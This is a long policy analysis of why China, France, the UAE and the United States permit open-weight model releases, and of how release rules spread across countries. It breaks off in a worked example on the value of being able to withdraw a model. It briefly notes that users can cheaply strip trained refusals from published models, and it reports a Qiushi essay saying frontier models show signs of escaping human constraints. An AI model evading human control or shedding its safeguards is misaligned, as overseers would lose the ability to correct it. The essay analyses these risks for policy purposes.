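Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their chips to a popular model without waiting for its developer's permission. Sharma reports that eight of them had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in the spring.

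Beijing also wants its ministries, banks and armed forces to be able to run models offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off. They need the weights for this, but a developer could give them private copies without publishing the model. The diplomatic and commercial motives do more to explain publication.

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause. They saw no guarantee that this support would continue.

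#### Free weights and dependence

Sharma argues that China gives weights away because countries that use them will come to depend on the technology around them. The precedent is in telecoms, where the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit in 2006 to build a national phone network, without asking it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia could no longer do without ZTE, and had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

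The United States also found it expensive to reverse this kind of dependence. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later.

The weights are free, but the chips, cloud services and trained staff are not. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. If engineers learn Chinese tools and companies build up years of work on Chinese models, switching away becomes more expensive each year. Users can keep the old weights forever, but an old model soon falls behind and they need the next one. Sharma therefore thinks China's power comes from being the supplier that everyone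 must return to.

Sharma admits that this dependence is still shallow. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and the main regional models in South-East Asia deliberately mix Chinese and American bases. A ministry can switch models by the next quarter, which is much easier than replacing a phone network with equipment on thousands of towers. The argument therefore explains what Beijing may be hoping for better than what it has achieved. If Beijing ever withheld a model to exert pressure, it would also give every customer a reason to look for another supplier.

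#### What might change Beijing's mind

Xi's July speech also called for security and control, and ended by urging better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster reads the two halves of the speech together, because the Chinese government usually insists on both development and security, even when they conflict.

The warnings have since become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials who take the warning seriously will find it harder to defend publishing model weights they cannot withdraw. The warning is not necessarily an argument against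 open weights, though, because developers could lose control of a closed model too.

Webster considers several events that might lead Beijing to restrict releases. Webster doubts the common suggestion that open models will help dissidents organise against the Party, because people in China have to identify themselves at several points when they use the internet, and anyone trying to reach a large audience would probably be traced. The strongest models also need hardware worth millions of dollars.

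A cyberattack is more plausible. Webster expects that China would face the kind of blame it faced over Covid if criminals used a Chinese model to cause a disaster. But a more capable model might not make officials feel much less safe, because they already consider China very exposed to American hacking. Besides a model, an attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive.

A demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might alarm leaders more. But they could respond without ending open release, by ordering developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or to train models to refuse dangerous requests. They might decide this was enough, although users can undo trained refusals.

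The last consideration in Webster's account is that China is behind the United States in AI. Chinese experts told Webster that if AI becomes dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, which would give Beijing time to stop the next release. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people can run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that can, the United States, already has better ones. Both arguments would fail if a Chinese developer took the lead. The first also assumes that American companies would tell the world what had gone wrong.

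Chinese scholars have proposed limits on open release. Huang Li wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. At a Supreme People's Court discussion in May, Chen Bing proposed that developers should in principle not publish technology central to national security. The October draft export controls are much milder and would grant open releases automatic licences. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets them as a sign that Beijing can stop open releases but is not doing so now.

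People have expected China to restrict open-weight release since DeepSeek R1. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that a change might be close. Less than three weeks later, Moonshot published Kimi K3. Webster compares the wait to *Waiting for Godot* and suggests studying China's actual policy instead.

### France

France's main developer is Mistral AI, which three researchers founded in Paris in 2023 after leaving Google DeepMind and Meta. It announced its first model that September by posting a torrent link. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, under a licence that allows almost any use. Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, publishes smaller models for speech.

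Like the Chinese start-ups, Mistral was unknown to most customers and had far less money than OpenAI. Open weights made it known within months. They also appeal to European banks and public bodies that do not want to send their data to an American company. But Mistral has not released the weights of all its models. It kept the first Mistral Large closed when it announced the model and a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, and it did the same with Mistral Medium 3 in 2025.

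#### The 2023 negotiations

France defended Mistral's interests while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them. The European Parliament wanted binding duties. France argued that these would burden young European companies before they could compete with American ones.

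Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against strict rules. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, had also invested in Mistral. These ties make it hard to tell how far the government was defending a principle rather than one company.

Under the compromise, the Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have. Days after the deal, President Macron complained that Europe was regulating faster than its competitors, but France accepted the final text in February 2024.

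#### Policy since then

French policy has continued to favour technological independence. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and the closing statement listed openness among its aims. China signed it, while the United States and Britain refused. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

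Mistral gives France a better chance that somebody it trusts will make the next model. Publication helps indirectly by bringing Mistral users and engineers. The French army could get Mistral's weights under a contract even if Mistral published nothing, and French companies don't need a French developer to have their own copy of a model, since they can download Qwen.

EU law and commercial pressure both discourage open-weight release in France. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since August 2026, and France cannot exempt French developers from the Act. Mistral's investors expect it to earn money, which may give it a reason to keep more of its best work closed. French independence is also limited because Mistral trains its models on NVIDIA's chips.

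### The United Arab Emirates

In the UAE, company and state motives are hard to separate because state institutions make the main models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon family. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes the K2 family, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

Falcon briefly put the UAE among the leaders in open-weight AI. Falcon 180B, published in September 2023, was one of the largest open-weight models of its time and topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Later Falcon models have been much smaller. The largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion weights, and Falcon-H1R, from January 2026, has 7 billion.

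The university built K2 Think, released in September 2025, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In January 2026 it followed with K2 Think V2, which uses the university's own 70-billion-weight base model, and published the training data too. Few developers are this open, but neither family now competes with the best Chinese models.

The UAE's government wants AI to provide income that does not depend on oil, and in the 2010s it adopted a national strategy to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031. The UAE has about 11 million people, so it has few customers at home, and it has no famous technology company. Releasing free models attracts researchers and gives the UAE standing among countries that want an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. The models also serve Arabic speakers, whom foreign developers had largely neglected. In 2024 the parent body of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation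 Institute committed $300 million to a foundation for open-source AI.

The main pressure on this policy comes from the UAE's reliance on American chips. The institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips rented from Amazon. Since 2023 the country has needed American licences to import the most advanced chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 for G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company.

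Washington has used this influence before. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The United States could presumably include conditions on publishing weights in a future chip licence, although it is not known to have asked for any.

Abu Dhabi has also invested in closed AI. Its investment company MGX owns part of OpenAI, and G42 is building a data centre for OpenAI in the emirate. If open release threatened these investments, the government could lose a lot by continuing it.

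### The United States

The largest American developers of open-weight models are NVIDIA (Nemotron), Google (Gemma) and Meta. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Google, Meta and OpenAI keep stronger models closed, and NVIDIA earns most of its money from other products.

#### Government policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models and says they have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards in some areas of business and research. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and proposes giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power. The Biden administration had been more cautious, but in 2024 its telecommunications agency advised monitoring open-weight models without restricting them yet.

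Competition with China is the main argument for this policy. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise the world will build on Chinese ones. But supporting open models is not a priority everywhere in the White House. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security included crypto but left out open-weight AI.

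#### NVIDIA and Meta

NVIDIA profits from open weights because it sells the chips that run them. If a few companies owned all the good models, they would buy most of the chips and could bargain hard over the price or design their own, as Google already does. Open models create thousands of smaller customers. Sharma thinks this is also why NVIDIA helps foreign governments build their own AI when other American companies do not, although those governments may end up depending on NVIDIA.

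In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would accept models from every developer and not require NVIDIA's chips. The sale still gives the main American platform for open weights an owner with a strong interest in keeping them legal.

Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away and gains if outside developers improve it. It still released Muse Spark as a closed model earlier in 2026, a change of strategy that *Life After Llama* describes. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as distilled from Muse. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run locally, but Meta did not release the weights of the larger closed model. Constellation Research's *Meta releases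 open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta also planned an open Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents the company's interest as a national one. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he called for "removing the hurdles" that make it harder for American open models to compete.

OpenAI probably had mixed motives for releasing gpt-oss. Some customers need to run a model on their own machines, and by the summer of 2025 Chinese companies were supplying most of the good ones. OpenAI could win some of those customers with a model slightly weaker than its best, with little harm to its main business.

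#### The review that leaves out open models

The Trump administration finished the framework for its voluntary pre-release review of AI models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

People who attended briefings on the framework described its contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework also says that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

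Under the US review, officials would test a model that its developer could still withdraw, but not one whose weights were about to become public. That is backwards if the aim is to catch irreversible mistakes. The gap has mattered little so far because the strongest American models are closed and the review is voluntary. It would matter much more if an American company decided to release the weights of a leading model.

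Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), explained the exclusion by saying that a system based on voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models. That is true, but it does not explain why American models were excluded too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

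Lobbying may have contributed. NVIDIA staff took part in the White House meetings on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has shown that those meetings determined the outcome.

The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that on 4 August officials told AI companies they were considering adding open models.

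#### A trade with the closed developers

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to get more American open models. The leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. In return, a developer would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

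A regular release schedule matters because American releases are now occasional and voluntary, so a business cannot plan around the next one. With regular releases, many hosts could offer the same American model, and competition would push its price towards the cost of running it, as already happens with Chinese models.

The proposal would require publication, so much would depend on the evaluation. If evaluators passed only models no more dangerous than those already available, the public would gain American alternatives at little extra risk. But evaluators would be under pressure to pass models if Congress judged the scheme by how many were released. A developer could also decline the protection and publish nothing.

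### The political-freedom argument

In "Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom," published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest. If the model is closed, the plan passes through a company's servers, where an employee or spy might steal it or a government might demand it. Running an open-weight model on the dissident's own laptop keeps the plan on that laptop. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people living under authoritarian governments do not have.

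Gladstein writes from experience. In the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including people from Serbia, Afghanistan and Venezuela. The activists have made apps for the families of political prisoners and tools for organising protests more securely.

The privacy argument is sound, but a local model protects only the work done on the device. The dissident still has to send the plan to other people, and a government that watches every large platform can catch them then, which is why Webster's doubts about Chinese dissidents apply here. Police can also seize the laptop. Governments can use the same weights for surveillance, although the richer ones could build or buy something similar.

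Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. Most activists cannot afford the hardware to run Kimi K3. The models that matter most to them are therefore between these two, small enough to run on a good computer and well below the frontier. A government could restrict the most dangerous models and still leave activists most of what they can use now, but this would become harder as small models improved.

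No government seems to allow release mainly to help dissidents. China certainly does not, but its models may be among the most useful to an activist in Iran if someone has removed the political censorship that developers train into them.

### Which motives would last

The table shows how two changes might affect each of the main motives: a serious incident involving an open-weight model, and the country or company with that motive taking the lead. Nobody has seen such an incident on a large scale, so the entries in that column are judgements.

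| Motive | Who has it | After a serious incident | After taking the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting attention and trust | Chinese start-ups, Mistral | Weaker, especially for the model's developer | Much weaker, because customers would come anyway |
| Too few chips to serve users | Chinese start-ups | Unchanged | Unchanged until they get more chips |
| Selling chips | NVIDIA | Strong, but harder to defend in public | Unchanged |
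| Diplomatic standing | China, UAE | Could reverse | Strong, but the gift costs more |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | France, China | Strong, but private copies would often do | Strong, but private copies would often do |
| Not leaving the field to a rival | United States | Depends on what the rival does | Weaker |

A company's commercial reasons for publishing weights change with its market position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and they keep their best models closed. ByteDance and Alibaba have customers of their own. ByteDance publishes less than the start-ups, and Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. Companies that trail the leaders don't always publish either, since Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though it was behind in coding. If Moonshot or Z.ai had the best model in the world and enough chips to sell access to it, the company would have much less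 reason to give the weights away.

A disaster traced to a Chinese model would damage the reputation Beijing hopes to gain from open release, and Webster thinks officials might then stop open release of the most advanced models while still allowing others. A disaster traced to an American model might lead Washington to add open models to its review, a step officials have already discussed. France and the UAE have fewer advanced models to restrict, but they would face pressure from the EU and from American chip licences.

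The American fear of leaving open-weight AI to China is the motive most likely to change, because it depends on what China does. If China kept publishing models after an incident, American companies would argue, as they did in their July letter, that a ban at home only pushed users to Chinese models. If China stopped, that argument would become much weaker within months, as the last Chinese models fell out of date.

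## Do strict release rules spread abroad, or do lenient ones win?

A country's release rule affects what people elsewhere can download, and it may also change what other governments allow. Companies sometimes follow a large market's strict rules everywhere because it is easier than making two versions of a product. This is called the Brussels effect, after the city the EU's main institutions are in. If it worked for published weights, one strict market could protect everyone. In a race to the bottom, governments instead loosen their rules to attract or keep an industry, and even those that want limits give them up.

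### The Brussels effect

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its rules without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Companies sometimes change their products worldwide, and foreign governments sometimes copy the EU's laws. Privacy law is the usual example. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, criticises the EU for imposing rules on countries that had no say in them, but agrees that the EU's privacy rules spread widely.

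In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers, and not to capital, which can.
- Companies would rather make one version of the product than several.

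Published weights fit the last condition unusually well. A developer cannot give Europeans a safer file and everyone else the original, because Europeans can download the original too. Developers also wouldn't want to train a leading model twice. If the EU could make developers leave dangerous biology out of the training data, the whole world would probably get the safer model.

The condition about market size is the main difficulty. A company will obey a European rule if its profit in Europe is greater than the cost of obeying. If obeying costs €10 million a year, a developer that makes €200 million from European subscribers will obey, but one that gives its weights away and makes only €4 million from European customers would do better to close its European service. Europeans could still download its model.

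The EU can also fine a developer, but it would struggle to collect from a company with no office or money in Europe. Bradford points out that consumers cannot move to escape European law, but that gives the EU little power over the developer here, because a hospital in Munich can get the weights without the developer doing any business in Europe.

A developer can also divide the market without making a second file, by excluding Europe in its licence, as Tencent has done. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a clear exclusion of the EU transfers the developer's legal duties to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there.

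### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission counts uploading the weights to a public site as placing the model on the market. The developer must document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

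A developer of an open-source model doesn't have to write the documentation, provide the information for other companies or appoint a representative, but still needs a copyright policy and a data summary. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but Kimi K3's probably does not, because large hosts have to negotiate with Moonshot.

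These exemptions end if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is very likely above the threshold.

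The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, though it can argue that its model does not pose the risk. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Even if the Brussels effect spread these rules everywhere, they would add testing and paperwork but would not ban open release, unless the Commission decided that a particular model was too dangerous to publish.

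The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to 第一财经, it can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though that would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

#### The code of practice

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, which the European Commission says reduces paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, an exemption much like the one in the American rule of January 2025. A Chinese release could therefore relax a European duty to protect closed models from theft.

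OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral have signed the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and as of January 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Revenue from European businesses probably explains more of this split than publishing weights does, since Mistral, IBM and Microsoft also publish weights, although Meta earns a great deal in Europe too.

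### Has the Act changed any open release?

No developer outside the EU is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed an open release worldwide because of the Act. Meta published Muse Glimmer eight days after the Commission's powers began, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of outside testing, but it is not known to have done so because of the EU. Smaller changes, such as fuller documentation, would be harder to detect.

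In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold an upcoming multimodal model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The main dispute was over data protection law and Meta's use of Europeans' posts for training, not the AI Act. Meta still released the model elsewhere, so European law limited who had permission to use it but didn't prevent its release.

Chinese developers have mostly stayed out of the EU's codes. 张颖 (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, reports that about 190 organisations signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. No Chinese model developer was among them, and the only Chinese-owned company named was the computer maker Lenovo. 张颖 writes that signing in order to expand in Europe might conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced weights abroad, while staying out means higher compliance costs and no influence over the rules.

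The same article describes European companies already turning to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and because the American directive of June 2026 showed how suddenly access to a closed model could end. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. The EU has some influence over Alibaba because the company could lose its European customers, but much less over a start-up that only uploads model weights.

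#### Enforcement so far

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones for those whose models pose systemic risk. 张颖 puts the number of recipients at more than 30, but the Commission did not publish the list. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies sell access to closed models and have European customers, so they are much easier to regulate than a foreign developer that gives its weights away.

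The Commission also has only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size would find it difficult to test every leading model even if all the developers cooperated.

#### A forecast from 2022

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the EU's AI Act had any rules for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the Act to spread abroad through both companies' products and foreign laws. They were most confident about "high-risk" products such as medical devices. They thought "foundation models", which other companies build products on, might follow because developers would want those products to meet EU requirements by default.

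That has partly come true for closed models, since most of the leading American developers signed the code. It is too early to judge the forecast for high-risk products, because EU lawmakers postponed most of the obligations for them. Siegmann and Anderljung also counted the EU's regulatory capacity as an advantage, which looks optimistic given how small the evaluation unit is.

Some expected China to be more likely than the United States to copy European AI law. But at least on compute, China has proposed the American threshold of 10^26 operations rather than the European one. American states have adopted some duties that resemble Europe's, including safety plans and incident reports, although the federal government has resisted binding rules.

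Bradford expects the EU to turn to international agreements where the Brussels effect does not reach, and it seems to be doing so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an agreement on AI security despite American opposition.

### The race to the bottom

A race to the bottom begins when a developer can credibly threaten to leave. Suppose two countries would prefer to restrict dangerous releases but also want the jobs and taxes that AI companies bring. If one loosens its rules, companies may move there, so the other loosens its own to keep them, and both end up with weaker rules than either wanted.

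Published weights make this worse in one way. If an AI developer moves to a more lenient country and publishes the same model there, the country it left loses the company and still faces the danger, whereas a country that loses a factory to a more lenient neighbour at least gets rid of the smoke.

There is also reason to doubt that developers would move abroad to escape strict release rules. A developer will move only if the added freedom is worth more than the cost of moving, and giving a model away brings in little money directly. A start-up that depends on open weights for publicity might consider it, but a company with a large business in closed models would be unlikely to relocate thousands of employees just to be allowed to release a model's weights.

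#### What a developer can move

Researchers are fairly mobile. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count in which more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. But governments can restrict the movement of people as well as files. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* describes new Chinese regulations that expressly allow officials to stop Chinese citizens from travelling abroad in cases involving technology exports.

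Chips are harder to move abroad. A developer can rent them in another country, but American rules on remote access and chip exports apply in many of the countries it might move to. An American developer that left to escape a release rule would still depend on the US government for access to chips.

A company can change its legal seat with some paperwork, but this often achieves little. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that serve the EU market, so one that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply. Moving does help a developer escape a rule that depends on where it operates, such as an export control, though China now requires registration when a foreign owner takes over listed technology.

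#### Threats and departures

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later opened offices in several European cities and signed the Act's code of practice. During negotiations over the Act, French politicians worried that it would hurt Mistral, but the company is still based in Paris.

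The clearest example of a company relocating is Manus, which moved from China to Singapore. Beijing could still block its sale to Meta, so a company that relocates may not escape its old government. But Manus sold a service built on other companies' models, so its move is weak evidence about the effect of rules on publishing weights. No leading developer is known to have moved to another country to publish a model.

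Governments may still loosen their rules because they believe companies' threats to leave, and that fear can be enough to cause a race to the bottom. France's campaign to protect Mistral helped soften the AI Act, although no company had to move.

### California's SB 1047

California tested that fear in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

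Supporters of open weights objected first to the shutdown requirement. A developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so the early text seemed to make publishing weights impossible. Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

The second objection, which was harder to answer, concerned modified copies. The developer would also have been responsible for taking care over these unless someone had spent more than $10 million on the further training. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other critics warned that companies would stop publishing models if they might be held responsible for what strangers did with them. Removing safeguards from an open-weight model usually costs far less than $10 million, so the exemption would not have covered the most likely misuse.

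Wiener could not remove that responsibility entirely without weakening the bill's main purpose. If a developer knows that anyone can undo a model's safeguards for little money, reasonable care might mean not publishing the model. Critics saw this as a hidden ban on open models, while supporters could reply that it would prevent publication only where the danger was extreme. The bill would not have covered any well-known open-weight model of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

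OpenAI also warned that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that leaving would not help, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state. This reasoning, which also underlies the Brussels effect, was good for companies with Californian customers but would have been weaker for a foreign developer that only gave its weights away.

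Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he did not mention open weights. But he began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so fear of losing them may have contributed to the veto.

California tightened its rules a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that most worried open-weight developers, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care over modified copies. It took effect in January 2026. State rules have been spreading. New York's similar RAISE Act follows in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed their own bill in May 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

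### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both tightened their control of AI, which does not fit a simple race to the bottom. The United States briefly cut foreigners off from two closed models and later restricted remote access to chips. China proposed export licences for its most advanced models, and in its draft it adopted a figure already used in several other rules.

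| Rule | Training compute | What crossing the threshold means | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Developers report to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability and duty of care | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
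| US AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | 10^26 | Licence to export closed weights | The Commerce Department abandoned it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, with more for large companies | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, decree of 2026 | 10^26 | Duties to assess and manage risks | In force |
| China's draft catalogue, 2026 | 10^26, or one of two other tests | Export licence, automatic for open release | Draft |

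The American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the American rule left out open weights and the Chinese draft does not. The threshold may not matter much for Kimi K3, China's best-known open model. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach it, so the draft is more likely to cover the model because of its size than because of its training compute.

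#### Imitation

China's commerce ministry comes close to acknowledging that it borrowed from other countries. Its spokesperson said in answers to reporters that the major economies already had export controls of varying strictness and that China had referred to common international practice. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reprinted the answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). But the figure alone is weak evidence of copying, because a regulator that wants a round number above most existing models has only a few powers of ten to choose from.

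If China did copy the 10^26 threshold from the United States, it copied only the number and left out the rest of the policy. Both US federal rules that had used the threshold were gone by October 2026, and the Chinese draft adds ranking and model-size tests that those rules lacked.

#### Rivalry

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as an attempt to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. The ministry denies that the draft targets any country. But the same announcement also covers 12 solar technologies, in an industry China leads. Methods of making solar panels pose no cybersecurity risk, so protecting an industrial lead must be part of the purpose.

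Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the closed-door talks on foreign access to Chinese models to June 2026, the month of the American directive, but does not specify which came first, so the timing does not show that Beijing was simply retaliating. In *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) thought in July that the two countries were beginning to compete over AI rules as well as AI models.

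Rivalry can also push governments towards more open release. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The report's first group of recommendations covers building an American alternative. If Congress followed that advice, China's lenient release policy would have encouraged a similar one in the United States without any developer relocating.

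#### A shared danger

Part of the draft does seem to respond to a danger both governments face. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. The spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, and said AI must remain under human control. American officials also cited the risk of cyberattacks when they issued the June directive.

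The draft's treatment of open weights fits this explanation less well. A government worried mainly about misuse would give the most scrutiny to models it could not recall, but the draft makes it easier to publish a restricted model than to send it privately to one foreign customer. Convergence Analysis (2024) found no mention of open-source models in China's AI regulations from 2019 to 2023, and the new draft mentions them mostly to make their release easier.

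Imitation probably explains some of the draft's form, and rivalry probably explains much of its coverage. The controls on hacking tools probably come from shared danger. None of the three has yet led the United States or China to adopt a strict rule on publishing weights. Lenient release rules are winning for now, mainly because both governments see advantages in open models, not because developers have moved to the more permissive country.

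#### Pressure through chips

American limits on chips and distillation restrict a developer's supplies rather than its access to customers, and a Chinese developer can give up its European customers more easily than it can replace NVIDIA's chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is among the companies whose releases these limits are delaying. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the American government and American competitors.

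But this kind of pressure slows a developer's closed models as well as its open ones, so it gives the developer no reason to keep its weights private. It may even encourage open release, since a chip shortage is one reason Chinese start-ups publish their weights.

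## Should publishing weights be regulated more strictly than training?

A government could intervene when a developer trains a model, uses it in-house, sells access to it or publishes its weights. Publication is the only one of these steps that nobody can undo, but the United States and China allow it with few conditions. Regulating it more strictly would mean requiring more evidence of safety before publication than before any of the other steps.

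### The case for a stricter release rule

A developer that publishes weights gives up the controls it would have over a closed service, and makes a decision for people whose governments had no say. Italy could order DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, but it could not stop a fraudster abroad from using R1 to target Italians. Buytaert generally favours open weights, but accepts in *Responsibility follows control* that irreversibility is the best argument for restricting a release. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, publishing it could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control".

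#### What the ability to withdraw is worth

Suppose a model brings 10 units of benefit a month for 12 months. It has a 20% chance of also causing 50 units of harm a month, and after one month everyone will know whether it does. The developer can then shut down a closed model but cannot recall a published one.

| | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 × (10 − 50) = −480 | 0 |
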